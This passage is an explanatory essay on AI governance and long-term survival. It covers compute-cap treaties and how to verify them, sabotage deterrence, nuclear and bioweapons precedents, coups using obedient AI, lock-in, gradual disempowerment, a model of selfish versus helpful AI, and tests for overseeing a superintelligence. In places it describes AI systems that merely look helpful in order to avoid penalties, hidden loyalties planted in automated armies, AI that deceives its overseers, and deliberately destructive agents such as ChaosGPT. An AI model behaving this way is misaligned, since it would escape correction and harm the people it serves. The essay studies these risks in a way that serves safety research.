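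Inspectors would then have to check what the chips were doing. They could install cameras, measure electricity use, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether it gave the declared result. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If they still couldn't rule out banned training, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

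The draft bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on ways to train a model across many small, scattered clusters. It does not restrict specialised work, such as medical diagnosis.

**Verification.** The United States and China would each run their own intelligence operation and share the coalition's findings. Members would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.

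A serious weakness of these surprise inspections is that the Executive Council must approve them unanimously. The council would have only two members at first, so each could veto an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which served as the model, lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. A veto would arouse suspicion, but it would also give a member that was cheating time to move the evidence.

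To enforce the agreement, members would normally begin with trade restrictions, sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a member could sabotage an illegal project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The others would agree in advance not to treat this as aggression, provided it was necessary, proportionate and limited to stopping the project.

The agreement has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the limits once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and broadly agreed on methods that work for superintelligence. Governments would also need strong protection against misuse and a globally monitored project to build the AI. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up its large computing clusters and chip-making equipment, which would be hard to enforce against a nuclear power.

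### How fast a cap wears out

A fixed limit on training gets weaker as researchers learn to do more with the same computing power. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If a cap is *M* times below the dangerous level, and the dangerous level falls by a factor of *r* each year, the cap lasts

*t* = ln *M* / ln *r* years.

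With *M* = 100 and *r* = 3, that is 4.2 years. The factor of 100 is an assumption, because nobody knows where the dangerous level is.

The same trend makes cheating harder to find. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations today. The table shows how many H100s a secret project would need to train one in a year, assuming the same speed per chip as for the 16-chip cluster.

| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s needed |
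|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 3,200 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 360 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 120 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 40 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 13 |

Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. In this example, by the fifth year a project could train a dangerous model on a cluster too small to need declaring. The coalition could keep lowering its limits, but it would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers.

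The number of operations needed may fall by more than a factor of three each year. If everyone could use algorithms that improved 27-fold in a year, as in Anthropic's example of doubled progress, a hundredfold margin would last about 17 months. A single discovery can also remove much of the margin without warning. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

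Restrictions on research are meant to slow this erosion. If they held the yearly improvement to a factor of 1.5, the hundredfold margin would last about 11 years instead of four. Making the cap ten times stricter would add only about two years if research continued at its old pace. An agreement that has to last for decades therefore needs the research restrictions.

Enforcing restrictions on frontier AI research would mean monitoring people as well as machines. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. American and Chinese officials could interview them, keep track of where they worked, and place auditors in organisations likely to break the rules. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that researchers need computing power to test their ideas and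 that few people can advance the frontier, both of which help inspectors. It also notes that AI will probably automate much of the work, which could leave inspectors with hardly anyone to interview.

This has already weakened the draft. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were not obviously capable enough to advance superintelligence much, so they focused on training and let people keep running the models they had. Just over a year later, METR found that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration in Anthropic's research. A treaty signed now would have to control what existing models work on. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would require more invasive measures, and that nobody knows how well those would work.

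### A shrinking time to respond

Detecting cheating helps only if the other side has time to act. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan models a pause between two countries, one of them six months behind the other. At first, the follower gets 81 per cent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. It gets less of this help as the gap closes, so the follower would need 12 months, rather than six, to catch up with a leader that had stopped.

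Both countries' computing power keeps growing during the pause, even if they use none of it to build stronger AI, so a follower that starts cheating later catches up faster. It needs 12 months if it starts when the pause begins, but only 5.7 months if it starts two years later. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding the secret project before the follower catches up, inspectors would need a 17 per cent chance of finding it each month in the first case and a 33 per cent chance in the second.

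Better monitoring costs more, and neither country will pay more than the agreement is worth to it. In Gan's main example, the two countries can sustain the pause for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Safety research that both countries carry out and verify makes cooperation more valuable, which extends the pause from 18.9 to 25.5 months. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

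The exact figures rest on assumed costs and benefits, so they are not forecasts. But they raise a problem for long pauses such as Plan A, proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under Plan A, the United States and China would pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume it in 2040. The MIRI draft offers a possible remedy, because its Executive Council could limit the number of AI chips made each year. If total computing power stopped growing, the time a cheat needed to catch up would no longer shrink each year, at least while the research ban held.

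Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the harm from revealing secrets. An inspector who can tell what a military data centre is doing may learn things that an enemy could use. The MIRI draft would allow more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites, but a government would be most likely to hide a project at those sites.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence that needs no treaty, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Any state that tried to build superintelligence would expect its rivals to wreck the project, first through covert sabotage, then through open cyberattacks, and finally through strikes on its data centres. If every state believed this, none would try. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that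 a superpower would not stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into lasting dominance. It also argues that states would probably threaten each other's projects anyway, so it is better to make those threats stable.

MAIM can work between governments that distrust each other, but it requires each side to know roughly how close the other is to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Suppose a government thinks that domination by its rival would be as bad as nuclear war. It then has a reason to strike whenever it thinks the rival's project is more likely to bring domination than a strike is to start a nuclear war. If it puts these chances at 5 and 3 per cent, it strikes. The rival might put the chance of domination at 1 per cent and be taken by surprise.

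Better security could also make deterrence more dangerous. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage, rivals could deter them only by threatening missile attacks, which they consider dangerously unstable. Two conditions for survival therefore conflict, because the strong security a developer needs to protect its models from theft would also keep out saboteurs who wanted to stop it without bloodshed.

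The MIRI draft also relies on sabotage, but only to back up inspections and agreed limits. It cites the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and Stuxnet, a computer program reportedly built by the United States and Israel that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges. These cases show that states will attack a technology they fear, but Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas China or the United States could. Threats are more likely to work when both sides know which actions would provoke an attack and can prove that they have not taken them, which requires much of the verification that MAIM was supposed to do without.

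### What earlier agreements show

Rivals have limited dangerous technologies before. Their success depended partly on how visible cheating was, and partly on what a cheat could gain.

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or control every dangerous stage of the nuclear industry, starting with uranium mines. Violations would have been easy to recognise, because any national plant doing that work would have been illegal, whatever its stated purpose. The rule against undeclared chip clusters uses the same logic. But the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, and no country could have vetoed its own punishment. The Soviet Union, which was already building its own bomb, wanted the existing ones banned first, and the plan was never adopted. A freeze on AI would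 likewise leave China behind, so the United States would probably have to offer something in return.

Training an AI model releases no radioactive particles, so countries could not detect secret training the way American aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, by finding such particles in the air.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has had much more success. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and inspectors check their civilian plants. Making material for a bomb takes large facilities, and the process leaves traces. In 1992, samples from North Korea suggested that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. Intelligence from other countries helped inspectors identify further suspicious sites. Iraq hid a large weapons programme from inspectors, who visited only the sites it had declared. They learned the programme's full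 extent only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

North Korea continued its weapons programme after it was discovered, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and tested a bomb three years later despite international pressure. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and also built bombs. Scher and colleagues note that the treaty generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states lower than it might have been. Four failures in half a century is a good record for a nuclear treaty, but even one might be too many for a treaty on superintelligence.

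The Biological Weapons Convention shows how large a secret project can become when nobody inspects. It came into force in 1975 with no verification system. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its weapons programme, employing tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines. The same equipment can grow bacteria for vaccines or weapons, so analysts could not tell from satellite images what a factory was for. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its leading scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

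The Soviet biological weapons programme is the most worrying precedent for a ban on AI research. AI research is also hard to tell from permitted work, and it needs far fewer people than the Soviet programme did. The MIRI draft therefore relies heavily on whistleblowers, as the West relied on Pasechnik, but he did not defect until fourteen years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force.

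Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Few companies made them, substitutes were available, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Cheating could be detected because the chemicals mix into the air worldwide. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, were rising again, and a year later others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions soon fell. Making CFC-11 could not have let anyone take over the world, as building superintelligence might, so the cheats had less to gain and governments had less reason to protect them.

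Large clusters of AI chips resemble nuclear plants because they are expensive, come from few suppliers and use a lot of power, while research on algorithms is more like biological weapons work. As algorithms improve and dangerous models need smaller clusters, inspectors lose the advantages they have with nuclear plants and face more of the difficulties that kept the Soviet bioweapons programme hidden. An agreement would therefore be much easier to verify if it were signed early rather than a few years later.

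### Where governments stood in December 2026

Governments took several steps in the autumn of 2026, but the most prominent did not let the United States and China check each other. On 29 September, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors could gain experience that treaty inspectors would need, but the accord does not bind foreign companies.

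Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, along with ten companies. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed it. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Al Jazeera reported the appeal in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

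China's main step was to propose export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps. It would also exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers. The controls would not limit what Chinese developers build at home.

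The closest thing to a ban was the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September. The bill would outlaw superintelligence and AI with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that Casar's priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. The Democrats won both houses in November, which made strong AI legislation more likely, but any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

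An American ban on its own might gain only about six months, which is how long Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company would need to catch up. It would achieve much more as part of a bargain with China. Rendall and colleagues think such a bargain may be less difficult than many Americans assume, because China does not obviously behave as if it were racing to superintelligence. They also warn that China may start racing if American leaders keep insisting that there is a race.

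Countries could begin by cooperating on safety research, since none of them benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. Rendall and colleagues recall that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rival governments could share alignment methods in the same way, even before agreeing to any inspections.

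## Whether survival would last once superintelligence exists

Even if a treaty holds for long enough, researchers make the first superintelligence safe, and its developers deploy it without disaster, people will have to live with superintelligence for as long as civilisation lasts. Their long-run chances of survival then depend on how fast the yearly risk of catastrophe falls. Many people who worry about AI takeover expect this stage to need no separate preparation, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) calls the "all or nothing" view. On this view, humanity loses control for ever if alignment fails, and no other preparation matters, while if alignment succeeds, people can ask the superintelligence to solve their remaining problems.

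This view has considerable merit, because a superintelligence would be better than any human expert at designing vaccines, securing computers and brokering treaties. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work should wait for it. If AI will soon transform the search for new drugs, for example, a scientist who searches by hand today can help only the patients who fall ill before then.

But the view assumes that help will arrive before the problem does and that the people who need it will be able to use it. The table shows where MacAskill and Moorhouse think these assumptions fail.

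| Challenge | Can it wait? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | Mostly | It will probably come late, when better AI can help |
| Technology that alters what people want | Mostly | It will probably come late too |
| Engineered diseases and other new weapons | No | They may come before AI can defend against them |
| Seizure of power by a person or group | No | Weaker AI may be enough, and the winners would then control the superintelligence |
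| Rules for autonomous weapons | No | Governments are setting precedents now |
| Settlement of other star systems | Partly | Countries could agree to postpone it, but only before someone launches probes |
| Power-sharing between rival countries | No | The winner of a race would have no reason to share |

Before either has superintelligence, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's future resources to a 20 per cent chance of having everything, since even 20 per cent would make them enormously rich. Once one of them has superintelligence, it no longer needs a deal to share those resources. They would therefore have to sign one early and find a way to hold the winner to it, perhaps with AI systems that both sides trust to enforce the terms.

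Even with good advice from a superintelligence, delay is a problem because treaties take years to negotiate and politicians serve for years. Leaders may also ignore advice they dislike, as they often do with human experts.

### Destructive technology in many hands

Few groups can build a nuclear bomb, because the materials are hard to make. Bostrom imagined a history in which physicists discover that anyone can make one from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In the passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, governments might try to ban nuclear physics, or get rid of all glass, metal and sources of current. Societies might also break up into warring factions, which would stop using the bombs only when nobody could find the parts for another.

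Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis generalises the example. It holds that at some level of technology, civilisation almost certainly suffers devastation unless it has left the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, the police can't reliably stop crimes in advance, no authority can solve global problems, and people have such varied motives that somebody will want to cause destruction. *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* recounts his metaphor of an urn of balls, each representing an invention. A white ball greatly benefits humanity, while a black one by default destroys the civilisation that draws it.

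Superintelligence would let humanity discover new technologies much faster, including any that could destroy civilisation. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of progress into a decade or less, and suggest several possible technologies of this kind. One is mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. The human immune system would have little defence against them. Another is a swarm of insect-sized armed drones. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a single large aircraft hangar could hold one drone for every person on Earth.

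The more people have access, the more likely it is that one of them will try to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a million people could each release a civilisation-ending plague, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any year. The chance that at least one of them tries within a year is 63 per cent. Even a defence that stopped 99 per cent of attempts would leave a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe within a century.

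Nobody knows whether there is an undiscovered technology that would, by default, destroy the civilisation that invents it. If there is, an aligned superintelligence could refuse to develop it or keep the method secret. That would protect humanity for as long as every other system able to find the method also refused, including those built by less careful developers a few years behind. Some people will also try to make AI destructive on purpose, as the creators of ChaosGPT did soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023.

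### Defence that outpaces attack

People could survive a black ball without policing everyone if they had strong defences in place before many attackers had the weapon. Computer security is an early test of this, because AI has already made both attack and defence easier.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its new model Claude Mythos Preview, saying it was much better at hacking than earlier models. It gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software first. On 9 June it launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Defenders therefore had a head start of about two months, plus any time the safeguards added. A head start helps most when defenders can fix nearly every flaw in time, since an attacker may need only one that they missed.

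Formal verification could end part of this race. It means proving mathematically that a program has some property, such as never writing outside its own memory. These proofs used to take experts too long to be practical for most software. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) argues that AI will make them easy to produce. The AI can make mistakes, because a small, well-tested program checks each proof and rejects any invalid one, and the AI then tries again. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, by the verification company Galois, suggests that security might then depend on proof instead of a race to repair the next flaw.

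Recent progress in mathematics supports these hopes. Galois points out that AI-assisted systems have translated modern proofs that won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, into Lean and filled in missing steps. But a proof covers only the property someone chose to state. Proving that a program can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size doesn't rule out a crash on larger ones, and no proof about software prevents a criminal from tricking an employee into revealing a password.

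Nobody can prove that a human body is immune to every virus. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest defences that work against many diseases at once, such as ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air, stockpiles of good protective equipment, and networks that monitor for new pathogens. A superintelligence could improve the designs, but factories would have to make the equipment and workers would have to install it in many buildings. Drones look even harder to defend against, because a swarm currently costs much less than protection against it. The condition therefore seems within reach for software and possible for disease, but nobody has shown how to meet it for drones.

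### Seizing power with obedient AI

A dictator today depends on soldiers, police officers and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that AI aligned with the dictator's commands could do all their jobs and would never refuse. The same technology makes coups easier. A president could turn an automated army on the legislature, an engineer could hide an instruction in its software that makes the army obey someone else, or a company could build a robot army of its own.

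The danger from an AI that helps a head of government may come before the danger of AI takeover, because an AI acting alone would have to acquire the money, weapons and allies that a head of government already has.

A group could also come to dominate the world without using force. Suppose two economies follow the same path, with size e^(*t*²) at time *t*, but one is one unit of time ahead. At *t* = 1 the leader's economy is about 20 times the size of the follower's. At *t* = 2 it is about 150 times the size, even though the follower has grown exactly as the leader did before it. With ordinary exponential growth, the ratio would stay the same. Faster-than-exponential growth could therefore turn a small lead into military supremacy.

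Such a regime might last far longer than any in history. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) examines how an institution could use AI to preserve itself, once AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Past regimes fell to foreign armies, internal rebellions, the deaths of their leaders, or new technology that favoured different values. An AI doesn't die of old age, and its owners could store its goals in many places, with error correction to keep every copy exact. If working copies began to drift from those goals, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original and ask it to judge the case.

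Finnveden and colleagues conclude that an institution with unchallenged military and economic power could probably pursue its aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They claim only that such "lock-in" is feasible, not that anyone will want it, and their argument assumes that alignment works. Lock-in could also protect democracy, for example through a permanent guarantee of free elections, although a permanent code of laws that nobody could amend would deny people a say in their future.

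Guarding against a seizure of power requires AI that refuses to help with one, even when the order comes from someone with legal authority. Developers would have to write the rules for refusal in advance, including how sure an automated army must be before it refuses a president's order that may violate the constitution. Outsiders would also have to check that nobody had secretly given the system a different loyalty. But when people let an AI refuse orders, they give up some of their own power. They would give up less if the AI could refuse only in flagrant cases, such as an order to arrest the legislature.

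People who work at AI companies have leverage now that they may soon lose, because a strike would achieve little once AI did the research. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that computer scientists form a union and refuse to work for any company or government that crosses certain lines.

### How protection against misuse can help a tyrant

Measures against misuse conflict with measures against tyranny. Bostrom thinks that stabilising a vulnerable world would take "greatly amplified capacities for preventive policing and global governance". Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, likewise think containing a cheap "doomsday device" could require extreme surveillance. They mention the option of helping one actor gain a decisive advantage so that it could stabilise the world in an emergency, but that actor would also be very well placed to rule the world.

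The same surveillance can protect the public and entrench a government. Finnveden and colleagues list what a dominant institution would probably need to watch for: people building weapons of mass destruction, people building a rival institution of similar strength, and people leaving to settle space out of its reach. Almost everyone would want the authorities to catch people building such weapons, but a government that reliably catches people building a rival institution can never lose power to its opponents. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that surveillance could also expose people plotting a coup, but that helps only while the people who run it are loyal to the public.

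The definition of disaster matters here because not all disasters would be permanent. Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it kills 15 per cent of the world's population, or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade. That would be among the worst events in history, but humanity could recover from it, which it could not do under a permanent dictatorship.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a global police force there is a 30 per cent chance of devastation this century, and that one such disaster in ten would be permanent. The risk to long-term survival is then 3 per cent. A force that prevented every disaster but had a 5 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny would save many lives but make long-term survival less likely. If half the disasters were permanent, the risk without the force would be 15 per cent, and the force would be worth having. Someone who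 wants a global police force should therefore show that the threat is irreversible, as well as terrible.

Some designs would make the choice less stark. Inspectors could monitor a few dangerous materials, such as made-to-order DNA, and leave private conversations alone. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI negotiators could exchange secrets, report only the agreed deal and forget the rest. An AI inspector could likewise report only violations and forget everything else. Several governments could share control of it, under a mandate that expires unless they renew it. Strong defence also reduces the need for policing. For example, governments have less reason to monitor biologists if cities can filter pathogens out of the air.

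### Institutions that no longer need people

Humanity could also lose its power without a coup. Governments and companies need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives ordinary people some influence over them. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this influence could wear away as AI takes over such roles. Present incentives might be enough to cause this, even without a sudden leap in AI ability or a hostile AI. Companies would make more money by replacing their managers with better AI ones, and ministries would make better decisions. After enough of these changes, companies and governments could run well without people and would have less reason to serve them.

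Even if every AI system were aligned and faithfully served its owner, a government that relied on taxes from data centres might stop caring what its citizens wanted. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that political rights for AI could make citizens lose influence faster. If each copy of an AI had a vote, most power would go to whichever systems copied themselves fastest.

A defender of the "all or nothing" view can reply that aligned AI would warn people, who could then vote to stop the process while their votes still counted. A slow danger does leave more time for this than a coup would. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, observes that they share the assumption that AI progress will be uninterrupted. If people noticed what they were losing and resisted, they might interrupt that progress. But a warning might not be enough, because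 a country that slowed automation could fall behind one that did not.

Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost every realistic means of restoring their influence, so delegation alone is not a failure. To avoid permanent disempowerment, people need the right to overrule AI systems, practical ways to replace them, and institutions that can revise the whole arrangement. All three have to work in practice. A hospital run by AI can go back to human doctors if it still trains some, but a legal right to do so is of little use when nobody has practised medicine for thirty years.

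### Futures that nobody chose

Competition could lead people to give up control even if nearly all of them wanted to keep it. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the spread of farming as a precedent. Early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. Probably few of them wanted this, but nobody was in a position to choose otherwise.

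Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. In one scenario, AI minds that work harder displace those that spend time on anything else. In Bostrom's extreme version of this scenario, the minds stop being conscious because consciousness doesn't help them compete. In another scenario, settlers who use all their resources for reproduction gradually take over space from those who want to do something else with it.

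Such pressure looks weak today because rich countries can afford inefficient choices. Many restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Assadi suspects this freedom is temporary. Growth in wealth per person must stop if there is a limit to what people can make from a fixed stock of resources, and slower technological change would give competition more time to eliminate inefficient practices.

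Assadi considers three possible safeguards:

- World government: leaders could ban practices that bring an advantage but that people don't want.
- Strong multilateral coordination: separate states could agree on such bans and keep to them.
- Strong defensive advantage: each community could protect itself so easily that it had no need to copy more aggressive neighbours.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable unless world government, coordination or defensive advantage appears, its probability is at least the probability that none of them does. For example, if world government has a 30 per cent chance, coordination a 40 per cent chance without world government, and defensive advantage a 30 per cent chance without either, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 29 per cent. To bring this minimum below 1 per cent, each safeguard would need about a 79 per cent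 chance of appearing when the ones before it had not.

The argument is weak where it calls this outcome inevitable. Finnveden and colleagues mention that advanced AI systems might be equally good at gathering resources whatever their final goals. An AI that wanted to fill the Galaxy with music could first compete as hard as any rival and compose later, so competition would not favour one set of values over another. This works only if the AI can postpone composing, and if rivals never stopped threatening one another, it would have to do so for ever.

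An evolutionary future might also turn out well, as Assadi acknowledges. Farming, for example, eventually made modern medicine possible. But if the competition never ended, humanity would permanently lose the ability to shape its future, however comfortable people were.

World government would stop the competition but bring back the danger of tyranny. Defensive advantage looks better, because it also protects people against terrorists and conquerors without concentrating power in one place. But foreign armies could no longer remove a dictator, so strong defences would be safest if they arrived when most governments already answered to their citizens.

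### A model of humans and AI evolving together

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, November 2026) models this worry mathematically. In the model, families of AI systems compete to make more copies of themselves. Each system either helps people, which uses up a fraction *c* of the resources it could have put into copying, or works only for itself. Occasionally a failure strikes a whole family at once, because its members share the same weights and infrastructure. People can restore damaged systems, and they try to favour the helpful ones.

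Helping people therefore works like insurance. A family that never helps grows faster in normal times, but it may get no rescue when it fails. Let *p* be the chance of a shared failure in each cycle of training and deployment, *s* the chance that people restore a helpful system (they restore an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*), and *a* the AI's own capacity to recover, as a fraction of what people provide. If people give no other rewards, natural selection favours a family in which the helpful share is

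*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *a*)/(2*s* − 1),

or 0 or 1 if the formula gives a value outside that range. It applies when *s* is above one half.

Humans can survive as AI becomes ever more abundant only if the helpful share of AI activity is large enough for its benefits to outweigh the harm from the rest. If AI's influence can grow without limit, the required share is harm/(harm + benefit), where harm is measured per unit of selfish activity and benefit per unit of helpful activity. If selfish activity does half as much harm as helpful activity does good, the required share is one third. The table uses *p* = 2 per cent and *c* = 5 per cent.

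| People's accuracy, *s* | AI's own recovery, *a* | Helpful share, *f* | Above one third? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 40% | Yes |
| 90% | 0 | 28% | No |
| 100% | 0.1 | 30% | No |
| 90% | 0.1 | 16% | No |

Selection can thus favour AI that is partly helpful but not helpful enough. Small errors by people, or a little independence on the AI's part, are enough to make its help insufficient. Luck also matters. In one set of 1,000 simulations that differed only in when failures struck, and in which a growing human population could restore more systems, the helpful share passed the required level within ten human generations in 52 per cent of runs.

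Punishing selfish systems helps only up to a point. In an example where people misjudge a tenth of systems, genuinely helpful systems do best if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 per cent of a selfish system's copies. With a harsher penalty, systems that merely look helpful do better, because people sometimes penalise genuinely helpful ones by mistake. The effects of control can also fade if people stop favouring helpful systems. If helping then leaves a system with 5 per cent fewer copies each AI generation, and there are 50 AI generations to one human generation, the ratio of fully helpful to selfish systems falls to about 8 per cent of its former value in one human generation.

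The model also includes a version of gradual disempowerment, in which people become less able to control AI as it becomes more reliable. Keeping the ability to manage without AI puts people at a disadvantage in normal times and helps only when AI fails. Selection favours keeping this ability in a proportion equal to the chance of failure divided by the size of the disadvantage. If AI fails in 3 per cent of human generations and the disadvantage is 30 per cent, the proportion is 10 per cent.

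Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of parameters, and the helpful share exceeded the required share in 2.4 per cent of the baseline draws. As they make clear, this is not the probability of human survival, because they chose the ranges as illustrations and nobody has a record of shared AI failures from which to estimate *p*. The figure rises to 99.7 per cent with more favourable ranges for all four main groups of parameters. With the baseline ranges, it rises to 36.4 per cent if helpful systems are rewarded in normal times with 20 per cent more copies than they would usually produce.

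The baseline draws also assume that AI can't recover from failures without people. This favours helpfulness, because if AI could restore itself with even a tenth of people's capacity to do so, there would be no helpfulness in 95 per cent of the draws. But AI that depends entirely on people is also harmed when they decline. In a related version of the model, such AI can't drive the human population to zero, so missing the required share doesn't necessarily mean extinction.

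A larger doubt is whether AI will evolve in this way at all. Developers choose what to train, and selection would have little effect if an institution kept resetting its AI to the original goals, as Finnveden and colleagues describe. The model also assumes that people inherit their willingness to reward good behaviour, whereas a law can change it within a year. The model is most relevant if many AI developers compete and nobody coordinates them. Its useful and fairly robust lesson for that case is that gratitude that benefits all AI systems equally gives none of them a reason to be helpful. Customers and governments would have to recognise which systems behave well and reward those in particular.

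### Holding a more capable authority to account

People might give a superintelligence limited authority over some of these dangers, such as policing engineered diseases, on the understanding that they could take it back. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether people could supervise it. Democracies already delegate power to central banks and courts that know more than most voters. This works because legislators can follow their reasoning well enough to judge the results, and can change the law. Rost argues that nearly all theories of government assume this rough equality of understanding.

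Rost sets six tests for such an authority:

- Legitimacy: it has a right to rule, which superior knowledge alone doesn't give it.
- Accountability: it has to explain its decisions, and people can penalise it for bad ones.
- Corrigibility: people can correct it or shut it down without needing abilities greater than their own.
- Non-domination: people can effectively contest what it does.
- Subsidiarity: it handles only problems that lower levels of government can't.
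- Resilience: the arrangement doesn't collapse under stress.

A superintelligent authority has deep structural failures on four of the six. Rost thinks better institutions could deal with two of these failures by limiting the authority's scope and making the arrangement more resilient. The other two would need new political theory. One is that citizens can't endorse reasons they can't understand. The other is that a permanently superior AI would have unchecked power to interfere with people. On the account of freedom that Rost takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, this would make them unfree even if the AI were kind and never used its power.

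The tests also stop being independent when applied to a superintelligence. A court may catch what a parliament misses in overseeing a central bank, but both rely on the same limited human ability to tell what a superintelligence is doing, so whatever deceives one will probably deceive the other.

Rost's standard is strict, since an authority that fails any one of the six tests fails overall, and he concedes that existing institutions don't pass them all perfectly. An authority could fall short of full legitimacy without ending humanity's ability to shape its future. For survival, the most important test is corrigibility, which an authority can pass even if people don't understand its every decision. A patient who can't follow a surgeon's reasoning can still find out how many of the surgeon's other patients lived. Citizens could judge an AI that ran the electricity grid by how often the lights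 went out, and replace it if they had kept another way to run the grid. They could not judge it this way if it also controlled the news and the official statistics, or if its mistakes would take fifty years to appear.

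## Choosing evidence that tells the hypotheses apart

Each condition for survival has people who think it will be the hardest to meet, and other people think that none of them needs a special effort. Most of the dispute is between four hypotheses:

- Slow change: AI will spread over decades, so people can adapt to it with ordinary rules, as they adapted to electricity.
- Skill: survival depends mainly on whether researchers learn to align superintelligence.
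- Coordination: researchers could learn to align it, but only if rival companies and countries give them enough time.
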